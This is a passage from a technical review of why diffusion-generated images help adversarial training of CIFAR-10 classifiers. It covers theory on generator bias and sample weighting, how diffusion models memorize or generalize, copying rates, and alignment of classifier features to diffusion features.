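The left-hand quantity is the error in learning the true weights, and the other is the error in learning how the inputs vary. The second error disappears when $\varepsilon = 0$. Extra unlabeled photographs can reduce it, which is a good reason to expect robust training to benefit from them. Generated images can't lower this bound or the one from Schmidt and colleagues. They can only bring a poor method closer to this bound.

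### A generator with the right assumptions

How could a generator fitted to the same data do better than training on the data directly? Xing and colleagues answer with a case in which the inputs have a known kind of structure. The inputs are again Gaussian with an unknown covariance, but inputs far apart in the list are nearly uncorrelated. More precisely, for every distance $k$ and every input $j$,

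$$\sum_{i:\,|i-j|>k} |\Sigma_{ij}| \le K k^{-\beta}$$

for constants $K$ and $\beta$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also more alike than distant ones, though photographs are far more complicated than this.

The obvious estimate of $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training set. It ignores the structure, and its squared error is on the order of $d/n_1$ for $d$ inputs. An estimate that shrinks or removes the covariances between distant inputs has a squared error of order

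$$n_1^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$$

which doesn't depend on $d$. With $\beta = 1$ and the dimensions of CIFAR-10 ($n_1 = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$), these orders of magnitude are about 0.06 and 0.0007. The constants could change the comparison, but the structured estimate has a large advantage.

A Gaussian generator with the structured covariance can then supply unlimited inputs for adversarial training. When $d$ is much larger than $n_1^{1/(2\beta+1)}$, the error from the generator is negligible next to the error from the labels. Plain adversarial training cannot use the structure because its loss is an average over the training examples. One could add the assumption directly to the robust learner, but for images nobody knows how to write it down. A generator can still supply the assumption when it exists only in the design of a network.

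This is the closest the theory comes to the original puzzle, because the generator uses only the classifier's training set, adds no information, and still makes the final model more robust. But the gain depends on the assumption being right. If distant inputs were strongly correlated, the classifier would learn a wrong covariance from the structured generator, and more samples would not correct it. The theorem doesn't establish whether diffusion models have a suitable prior for photographs.

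### Poor generators and smaller weights

Poor generators can still help if the training gives their samples little weight. Let $p$ be the original share, so that real examples contribute $p$ of the training loss and generated ones $1-p$. Simplify the model to one parameter, and let $B$ be the average gradient that the generator produces at $\theta_\varepsilon$, which would be zero for a perfect generator. If $V$ is the variance of a single gradient, assumed equal for real and generated inputs, the generator cost is proportional to

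$$(1-p)^2 B^2 + p^2\,\frac{V}{n_1} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{V}{n_2}$$

The $B^2$ term is the squared bias of the generator, and the other two are the sampling noise of the real and generated sets. In a plain mixture, where every example has equal weight, adding generated inputs lowers the noise but increases the bias, so the sum of the three terms falls at first and then rises. Xing and colleagues conclude that a small number of poor samples can help even when a large number would hurt.

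Choosing the weight separately removes the need to stop early. If $n_2$ doubles and each generated example gets half the weight, $p$ stays the same. The bias doesn't change, but the noise of the generated set falls. In their model, more generated data are therefore always better, provided that the weight is right. As $n_2$ grows without limit, the best original share in the formula above is

$$p = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V/n_1}$$

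which is always less than 1, so even a very bad generator should get some weight. This is a more direct explanation of the small gain from Gaussian images than the conditions that Gowal and colleagues proposed. Their best original share was 0.8 for those images, while Wang and colleagues found 0.3 best for a million EDM images. Taken literally, the formula puts the squared bias of the Gaussian generator at four times the sampling noise of the training set and that of EDM at less than half of it. A neural network is not a one-parameter model, so the numbers mean little, but the direction is right. The formula also fits the slightly lower best share for five million EDM images.

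Trying many weights takes a lot of computation, so Xing and colleagues adjust the weight automatically early in training. Their algorithm estimates the bias from the difference between the average losses on real and generated images, and the noise from the variance of the losses. They tested it by training a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled photographs. To imitate a flawed generator, they took half of the additional images from other photographs of airplanes and cars, and half from the other eight classes. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over ten runs.

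| Additional images | Equal weight | Automatic weight | Best fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78.5% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| 2,000 | 76.1% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| 4,000 | 81.7% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| 18,000 | 86.2% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

With equal weights, adding 2,000 images gave lower accuracy than adding 200, though the standard error is large (1.7 points). With a better weight, accuracy rose each time more images were added, as the theory predicts. However, the added images were all real photographs, so the experiment tests the weighting and not whether a generator can help without new information.

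### The assumption of independence

Theorem 1 assumes that the generator is independent of the real examples, but in the puzzle it was trained on exactly those examples. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the generator only returns random images from its training set. If it had been trained on a separate set of $n_1$ images, its squared bias would be about $V/n_1$, and the formula would give an optimal original share of one half, with half the error of using the generator alone. That is correct, because such a generator amounts to doubling the data. If it returns the classifier's own training images, the real and generated gradients are identical, and mixing them does not reduce the error at any share.

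Real generators are somewhere in between. They share some of the training set's errors. If $T$ happens to have too few green frogs, $S$ probably will too. The theorem treats these shared errors as if they could cancel, so it is likely to overestimate the benefit. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained on the same data needs separate analysis, which they provide for the structured covariance case.

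The theory also assumes that a model that does well on generated inputs will do reasonably well on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) proves that if real and generated images don't overlap at all, a flexible classifier can be as good as possible on the generated images and give the opposite answer on every real one. This can't happen if there is a limit on how fast the classifier and the true label probabilities change as the image changes. The excess error then depends on how often a real image is too far from the generated ones.

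Adversarial training imposes a limit of this kind around each training image, which might help explain why it can learn from imperfect images. But the limit applies only within the perturbation budget, which is small compared with the pixel distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Most real images are probably much farther than that budget from any generated image.

### Many dimensions and two-layer networks

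Theorem 1 also requires many more examples, relative to network size, than the CIFAR-10 experiments have. Xing studies linear regression where the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of labelled examples. Stage two uses only newly labelled data points, in unlimited supply and from the true distribution. In simulations with 100 labelled examples and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, two-stage training was better than plain adversarial training when there were many input variables per labelled example. Separating the stages can therefore help even when the sample isn't large.

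Robust training worked best with a labeller that was not the most accurate one. Using 50 examples and 200 inputs, Xing varied the strength of the labeller's ridge penalty, which pulls its weights toward zero. Without an attack, a penalty near zero was best. At attack budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, the best penalties were about 1 and 3, and at 0.7 the best was too large to fit on the chart. An attack evidently changes how much errors from noise matter relative to errors from shrinking the weights.

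Gowal and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, but the large differences in accuracy between their labellers could easily hide a mild preference for regularization. Testing whether the effect also exists for images would require labellers of nearly equal accuracy.

*Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression: Generated Data and Neural Networks* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer networks. When stage two has far more examples than inputs and the attack is moderately strong, the networks predict about as well as a linear model with a particular penalty on its weights. This makes the linear results more relevant, but it also means these networks don't build features such as eyes or wheels out of pixels, which is what makes image classifiers powerful.

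### Ordinary training on the same images

If label cost were the whole story, ordinary classifiers should gain little from generated images. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, study ordinary training in theory and in experiments, and they allow the generator to depend on the training set. They bound the gap between training error and test error by two quantities:

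$$\text{gap} \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\text{distance between real and generated distributions}}_{\text{fixed by the generator}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{error from finite samples}}_{\text{falls as generated data grow}}$$

They prove that, for Gaussian classes and for GANs, generated data don't make this bound shrink faster as the training set grows. The data can still lower the bound by a constant factor, which helps most when there are few examples, many dimensions and severe overfitting, as in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

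However, the bound only covers the gap, and a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. In their Gaussian model, the classifier is the average of the training examples, with the sign reversed for one class. With balanced classes, a large generated set only reproduces that average, as with the crude Gaussian images, so the classifier doesn't change. The gap shrinks because the generated examples are harder to fit, while the test error stays the same. As in the two-stage model without an attack, the generated data add no information that the classifier didn't already have.

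The results are different for real images. Zheng and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 with images generated by cDCGAN (an early GAN), StyleGAN2-ADA (a much better GAN), and the class-conditional EDM. The table gives the clean test accuracy of ResNet-18, with and without the usual random crops and flips.

| Generator | Crops and flips | No generated images | 100,000 | 1 million |
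|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | no | 85.76% | 86.80% | 86.47% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | no | 85.76% | 90.22% | 91.38% |
| EDM | no | 85.76% | 92.80% | 96.28% |
| cDCGAN | yes | 94.40% | 93.92% | 92.60% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | yes | 94.40% | 94.68% | 94.12% |
| EDM | yes | 94.40% | 96.15% | 97.50% |

Without crops and flips, the classifiers overfit badly, and images from every generator helped. With crops and flips, a million GAN images lowered accuracy, while EDM images still raised it by 3.1 points. Larger networks gained about as much from EDM images. The runs with more images apparently also had more training steps, but this can't explain the difference between generators, since the StyleGAN2-ADA runs were just as long.

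So ordinary training can benefit from generated images, which the linear theory rules out for pseudo-labelled data. The two results are compatible because EDM takes the class as an input and needs no classifier to label its images. Its images can therefore teach a classifier something about the classes that ordinary training on the same photographs did not. Xing and colleagues also claim only that robust training gains more, and they note that ordinary training can benefit from pseudo-labels that change during training. But the EDM result means that a smaller labelling penalty under attack can't be the main reason these images work.

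Whether robust training gains more than ordinary training depends on whether the gain is measured in accuracy points or as a share of errors removed. A million EDM images added 9.0 points of robust accuracy to WRN-28-10 and 3.1 points of clean accuracy to ResNet-18, but they removed only about 20% of the errors in robust training, compared with 55% in ordinary training. If robust accuracy can reach at most around 90%, the share of avoidable errors removed in robust training is still only about 25%.

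The results for StyleGAN2 are just as ambiguous. In Gowal and colleagues' robust training, its images raised accuracy by 3.7 points, removing 8% of the errors. In ordinary training with crops and flips, StyleGAN2-ADA images raised accuracy by less than half a point at best, but this removed 5% to 9% of the errors, depending on the network. The two experiments used different versions of the generator, and only Gowal and colleagues tuned the share of original images. Robust classifiers make more errors, which may explain much of their larger gain in points.

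## Studies of the diffusion model: how it fills the gaps between training images

Xing and colleagues' covariance example shows that a generator can improve a robust classifier without new information if the generator's built-in assumptions suit the data. In a diffusion model, those assumptions determine what the model generates in the gaps between the 50,000 training images. According to the smoothing explanation, the model replaces these isolated points with a continuous distribution close to the true one. But the training objective does not reward this, and a network that minimized the objective perfectly would only reproduce the training images.

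### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

DDPM's network estimates the noise in a blend $x_t = \sqrt{c_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-c_t}\,z$, which amounts to estimating the clean image $x_0$. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of all clean images that could have produced the blend, weighted by their probability. During training, the only candidates are the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, so the best possible guess is

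$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_t - \sqrt{c_t}\,x_i\|^2 / 2(1-c_t)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\big(-\|x_t - \sqrt{c_t}\,x_j\|^2 / 2(1-c_t)\big)}$$

Kamb and Ganguli explain in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) that sampling with this formula always ends at a training image. Each round moves the sample toward the estimate. When the noise is high, the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is a blur of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the closest training image gets more weight. This pulls the sample closer to that image, which raises its weight further, until it has nearly all the weight.

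Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, reduces the problem to a training set of two numbers, −1 and 1. If we add noise of variance $t$ without shrinking the numbers, the best guess for a noisy value $x$ is

$$\hat x_0(x) = \frac{e^{x/t} - e^{-x/t}}{e^{x/t} + e^{-x/t}} = \tanh(x/t)$$

For $x = 0.3$, the guess is 0.29 at $t = 1$ and 0.995 at $t = 0.1$. As $t$ approaches zero, the guess approaches 1 for every positive $x$ and −1 for every negative $x$.

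A diffusion model that fully minimized its training loss would only reproduce its training images, so a million samples would contain each CIFAR-10 training image about 20 times and add nothing to plain adversarial training. The gain in robustness therefore depends on the network not fully minimizing its loss, and on what it generates instead.

### Smoothing the denoiser instead of the data

When Chen trained small two-layer networks on the two-point problem with weight decay, they learned a ramp in place of the sudden jump from −1 to 1. At low noise, their guess was close to

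$$\hat x_0(x) = \begin{cases} x/(1-\delta) & \text{if } |x| \le 1-\delta \\ \mathrm{sign}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1, and stronger weight decay makes it smaller and the ramp wider. Chen then solved the sampling equation for the case where $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Suppose $\delta = \sqrt t$. At $t = 0.25$, a sample at 0.3 is on the ramp and ends at $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, a value that isn't in the training set. If sampling starts from the two training points with noise of this variance, about 16% of samples end between the points and the rest are copies.

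The ramp hardly raises the training loss, because at low noise nearly all the blends are close to −1 or 1. The loss barely constrains the network's output between those values, so the network's bias toward simple functions determines the output there.

Adding noise to the training data would also turn isolated points into a continuous distribution, but a much less useful one. If the two training points are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane, noise moves them up and down as much as left and right, so nearly all the noisy points are off the line between them, whereas a smoothed denoiser keeps its samples on the line. Both training points have the same height, so the exact denoiser moves any sample straight back to that height, by an amount proportional to its distance. Local averaging doesn't change this vertical movement because it is proportional, so it smooths only the jump between the two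 points.

For photographs, the equivalent of the noisy points is the same 50,000 pictures with added grain. Smoothing along straight lines between pictures wouldn't produce new frogs either, because a point halfway between two frog pictures in pixel space is a double exposure. The network has to fill the gaps in a way that suits photographs, and researchers have traced its ability to do so partly to its design and partly to how it trains.

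### Mosaics of patches

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. Each output pixel therefore depends only on a patch of the input around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation symmetry). Such a network can't compute the exact formula, which compares whole images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions. Each pixel $p$ makes its own comparison:

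$$\hat x_0(p) = \sum_{u} w_u(p)\; u_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_u(p) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t[p] - \sqrt{c_t}\,u\|^2}{2(1-c_t)}\right)$$

Here $x_t[p]$ is the patch of the noisy image around $p$, and $u$ runs over all patches of that size, at every position in every training image. Different parts of a sample can now converge on different training images, producing a mosaic whose neighbouring patches fit together.

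In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image. The exact denoiser can generate only those two images. A local denoiser with 3-by-3 patches can generate any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

This helps explain how 50,000 photographs could be enough. They are a tiny sample of all possible 32-by-32 images, but they contain about 51 million patches, and small patches vary far less than whole images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models of discrete data and shows that using patches reduces the number of possible patterns from $K^{HW}$ to $K^{w^2}$, for images of $H$ by $W$ pixels, patches of width $w$ and $K$ values per pixel. For black-and-white images of CIFAR-10's size and 3-by-3 patches, the number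 falls from $2^{1024}$ to 512. The effect weakens if the dataset is small or the patches are large.

The patch formula also predicts the individual images that trained convolutional networks generate. Kamb and Ganguli matched the formula's patch size to the networks at each noise level, then gave both the same starting noise. On CIFAR-10, the formula accounted for at least 90% of the variation in pixel values in the median image. The patches shrink during sampling, to less than about five pixels near the end, so distant parts of an image finish independently. On a dataset of clothing, both the formula and the networks produced trousers with three legs.

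DDPM also has self-attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image and so violate locality. For a CIFAR-10 model with such layers, the formula accounted for 77% of the variation in the median image, compared with 48% for the exact denoiser. In the largest group of samples, the network seemed to form a coherent object out of the mosaic of patches. The formula thus explains much of what a diffusion model generates, but less about how it makes objects recognizable, which matters most to a classifier.

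Patch mosaics resemble CutMix images, but their pieces are smaller and join without visible seams. This may be one reason diffusion images improve robustness more than CutMix images do.

### Models that agree without sharing data

A smoothed distribution is useful only if it reflects the true distribution rather than the peculiarities of one training set. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained two denoisers on separate sets of face photographs and sampled from both with the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the samples were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble any in their training sets.

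This agreement is strong evidence that diffusion models can learn something general, although two networks of the same design could also agree because they make the same mistakes. The result is also relevant to Xing and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the generator is independent of the classifier's training set. A generator that would have come out the same if trained on other photographs nearly satisfies that assumption. But CIFAR-10 has half as many images as the set of faces and much more variety, so models trained on it probably depend more on their particular training images.

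To see what the networks had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues split the denoiser's response to a noisy image $y$ into separate patterns:

$$\hat x_0 = \lambda_1 a_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 a_2 e_2 + \cdots$$

Here $a_k$ is the amount of pattern $e_k$ in the noisy image. The denoiser multiplies it by a factor $\lambda_k$, which is near 1 for patterns it keeps and near 0 for those it removes as noise. The patterns are ripples that adapt to each image, following its contours and filling the smooth areas between them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The networks partly used such ripples even on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. The preference for ripples is therefore a bias built into the networks, and it suits photographs.

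An ideal denoiser multiplies a pattern of strength $s$ by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ when the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Robust linear regression shrinks its weights by a factor of the same form, $v/(v+\lambda)$. In both cases, the model relies less on weak patterns. This may be one reason a denoiser's assumptions suit robust classification, although the parallel is exact only in simple models.

However, the ripples can't be the whole explanation. In *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) found no ripples in a diffusion transformer, and *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports the same difference between transformers and convolutional models. DDPM and EDM are mainly convolutional, but a transformer generated the ImageNet images that improved Huang and colleagues' classifiers.

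### Slow memorization

Convolutional design doesn't prevent copying when there are few training images. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes. With 1,000 training images, 92% of the samples were copies. The share fell to 61% with 2,000 images.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, explain the effect of dataset size by the order in which a network learns. They trained denoisers on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. Sample quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of faces $n$. The models began to copy training images only after about $300n$ steps, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and nearly ten million for the largest set. Between these two points, the model generates good new images, and this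 period lengthens linearly with $n$.

The delay in copying was still proportional to $n$ when every step used the whole training set. All the networks had then seen each of their images equally often, so larger sets don't delay copying only by showing the network each image less often. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the exact denoiser combines a smooth part, close to what unlimited data would give, with a jagged part specific to the training set. Neural networks learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as $n$ grows. Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the same two timescales for a simplified network trained on Gaussian data.

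This suggests that a generator could get more out of the same photographs than a robust classifier does, because it can keep learning from them long after adversarial training has begun to overfit. With batches of 512, $300n$ steps are about 150,000 passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues' classifier, when trained without generated images, reached its best robust accuracy after 91 passes. The comparison is loose, because the delay is much shorter with Adam, the usual optimizer for diffusion models. But Gu and colleagues trained EDM on all of CIFAR-10 for 12,000 passes without detecting a copy.

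EDM seems to have enough capacity to memorize much of CIFAR-10. When Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 images its own label as an extra input, more than 65% of the samples were copies of training images within the same 12,000 passes. Ordinary class labels also increased copying in smaller datasets, and random labels increased it about as much as true ones. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that larger networks copy more on CIFAR-10, and that weight decay or removing some of the network's connections reduces copying.

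Researchers disagree about how much of this is settled. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) consider it largely resolved why large diffusion models don't memorize: training stops long before they would. They still see what a model learns before that point as an open question. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) calls it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalize at all. The two papers are partly addressing different questions. Marion and Wu separate novelty, meaning samples aren't copies, from fidelity, meaning they follow the true distribution. Slow memorization explains novelty, but the smoothing explanation also requires fidelity. The crude Gaussian generator's samples were novel too, and they added less than a point of robust accuracy.

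### How often CIFAR-10 models copy

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best-known copying rates. A sample counts as a copy if it is abnormally close to one training image, compared with its distance to the 50 nearest. Sixteen diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, together generated about a million images. These included copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the dataset.

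The same paper tested published generators, drawing a million images from each. Six of them appear, from their names and FIDs, to be the ones that *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* used to train classifiers on generated images alone, so we can compare how much each generator copies with the robust accuracy of the classifier trained on its images.

| Generator | FID | Different training images copied | Robust accuracy, ResNet-18 |
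|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.2 | 232 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.9 | 150 | 45.0% |
| E2GAN | 11.3 | 95 | 39.6% |
| NDA | 12.6 | 70 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.6 | 57 | 32.4% |
| WGAN-ALP | 13.0 | 49 | 43.5% |

Apart from WGAN-ALP, the generators that copied more training images also yielded more robust classifiers. Copying itself presumably doesn't help, but a model that has learned more from its training set may both generalize better and copy more. The copies do little harm at these rates; DDPM, for example, copied less than 0.5% of the training images. DDPM also copied more than this version of StyleGAN, which counts against Gowal and colleagues' suggestion that StyleGAN2's images help less because the model memorized training images.

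Later counts are in the same range. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared 100,000 images from each of four CIFAR-10 models with the training set and found 426 to 530 close matches per model, so at most about one image in 200 was a copy. Many of the matched photographs appear in CIFAR-10 more than once, and the paper recommends removing duplicates before training.

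Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 EDM samples, but their test is likely to miss copies of duplicated photographs. It counts a sample as a copy only if the nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest, and for a copy of a duplicated photograph the two distances are about equal.

A diffusion model can depend on its training images without copying them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* also tested an attack that uses a model's denoising error to judge whether an image was in its training set. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack recognized about 71% of the training images, compared with less than 20% for attacks on ordinary classifiers. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports that the gap in denoising error between training images and unseen ones grows with training time and model size, even without exact copies. So the smooth distribution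 probably has extra density around the training images, and the generator shares some of the training set's chance features.

Training EDM with a separate label for each image would allow a direct test of the smoothing explanation. Gu and colleagues found that models that copy heavily from their training images also have nearly optimal FIDs. If smoothing produces the gain, a million images from such a model should improve robustness much less than a million ordinary EDM images, despite the model's excellent FID. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

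### Transferring features instead of images

Huang and colleagues took a different approach and asked whether a diffusion model can help a classifier through its internal features as well as its images. Their feature alignment adds a term to the adversarial training loss $L_{\text{AT}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} \;-\; \lambda \cos\Big( g\big(h(x+\delta)\big),\; h_{\text{DM}}(x_t, t, y) \Big)$$

$h(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's features on the attacked image, and $h_{\text{DM}}$ is a frozen diffusion model's features on the clean image with a little random noise added. A small network $g$ translates between the two sets of features, and the cosine is 1 when the features point in the same direction after translation. The classifier learns to compute from an attacked image what the diffusion model computes from a clean one. The classifier needs neither $g$ nor the diffusion model at test time.

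On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was the same EDM that had generated the images, so its features contain no outside information. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | Generated images | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.03% |

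Without generated images, alignment also raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%, so this gain can't come from having more images. But alignment adds only 0.7 points of robust accuracy when there are a million generated images, so the images seem to provide much of the same benefit. They also provide more of it than alignment does, adding nine points on their own.

A diffusion model's features are only slightly robust on their own. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on a frozen diffusion model's features, without adversarial training, and reported up to 56% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the same classifier scored only 39% under a 20-step PGD attack, which suggests that the random noise in its input had made AutoAttack less effective. Another of their classifiers, also randomized, did far worse when Huang and colleagues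 retested it. With the noise fixed, they found that a linear classifier on EDM's features resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but still needed robust training to be competitive.

They also adversarially trained the diffusion model's encoder as a classifier. It reached 55.76%, barely better than WRN-34-10 without alignment. The encoder's features evidently work better as a target during training than as a starting point.

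### What the noise-trained control isolates

Diffusion features might help simply because the network learned them from noisy images. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier with the same encoder design as EDM on images with the same amount of noise, then used its features instead of EDM's as the alignment target. The classifier's clean accuracy was similar to that of a linear classifier on EDM's features. With a million generated images, aligning to its features gave 62.62% robust accuracy, compared with 64.09% for EDM's features and 63.35% without alignment.

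The network design, the noise in the input and the added loss term were the same for both targets, so none of them is enough to produce the gain. The targets differed in what their networks had learned to do: one reconstructed images and the other classified them. A denoiser has to keep a frog's shape, pose and colours, while a classifier can discard everything except the animal's class.

Other differences remain. EDM had trained on many noise levels instead of one, and it received the image's correct class $y$ as an input, which could make its features a better target. Huang and colleagues report the control only with a million generated images, so the 2.4-point gain without generated images has no control. That gain is about the size of the gains from CutMix or temporal ensembling, so much of it could be ordinary regularization. The control also doesn't test smoothing itself, which would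 require using a diffusion model that had memorized its training set as the target.

Results with other targets suggest that rich features aren't enough either. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues tried features from three large pretrained networks, DINOv3, CLIP and MAE. MAE, like a diffusion model, learns by reconstruction, filling in hidden parts of an image. Training collapsed within a few passes with all three, even when $\lambda$ was reduced from 1.2 to 0.1. Huang and colleagues suspect that these features change too much when the input changes, because the networks didn't learn them by removing noise.

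On CIFAR-10, features from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised robust accuracy only to 63.60%. EDM's features worked better, although EDM was trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and Stable Diffusion on a far larger collection. What a diffusion model has learned about the CIFAR-10 distribution seems to matter more than the number of images it was trained on.

### Inside the trained classifiers

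Huang and colleagues also examined how generated images and feature alignment change the classifier's features. They measured accuracy as they added principal components, starting with the largest. Clean accuracy rose steadily toward its full value, but robust accuracy peaked and then fell, which suggests that attacks work disproportionately through the minor components.

| Training of WRN-28-10 | Components for 99% of clean accuracy | Components at peak robust accuracy |
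|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 14 | 9 |
| Real images, alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images, alignment | 15 | 23 |

Without generated images, the classifier needs 14 components for clean images, but those beyond the ninth make it less robust. With generated images, both numbers are 11, so the components it uses for clean images also work under attack. Ten equally spaced class centres span nine dimensions, so 11 components is close to the simplest possible arrangement. Huang and colleagues connect this to Hu and colleagues' finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The table seems to describe one network per row, so a difference of three components is weak evidence, but the jump to 42 is too large to dismiss.

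They also trained sparse autoencoders on the classifiers' features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each image's features from only 8, 16 or 32 of them. A low reconstruction error means that the features separate easily into distinct parts. According to one theory, networks store more features than they have dimensions, and adversarial attacks exploit the overlap. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, generated images lowered the reconstruction error, and alignment lowered it further. On CIFAR-10, alignment also made the active directions more different from one another, while generated images alone had no comparable effect.

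The lower error could be a result of robustness rather than a cause, since stronger adversarial training also reduces the error. Still, the analysis suggests that the images help by simplifying what the classifier learns, while feature alignment helps by making it more varied.

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the essential factor, partly because of the simpler features. The poor results with five-step EDM images limit this argument. But a low FID can't be sufficient, because copies of the training images would also have one.

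Generating many samples isn't sufficient either, but the number matters because the classifier learns the smooth distribution from samples. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 50,000 EDM images helped far less than a million from the same model. A small sample from a continuous distribution is still a set of isolated points, and a robust classifier can memorize those as well.
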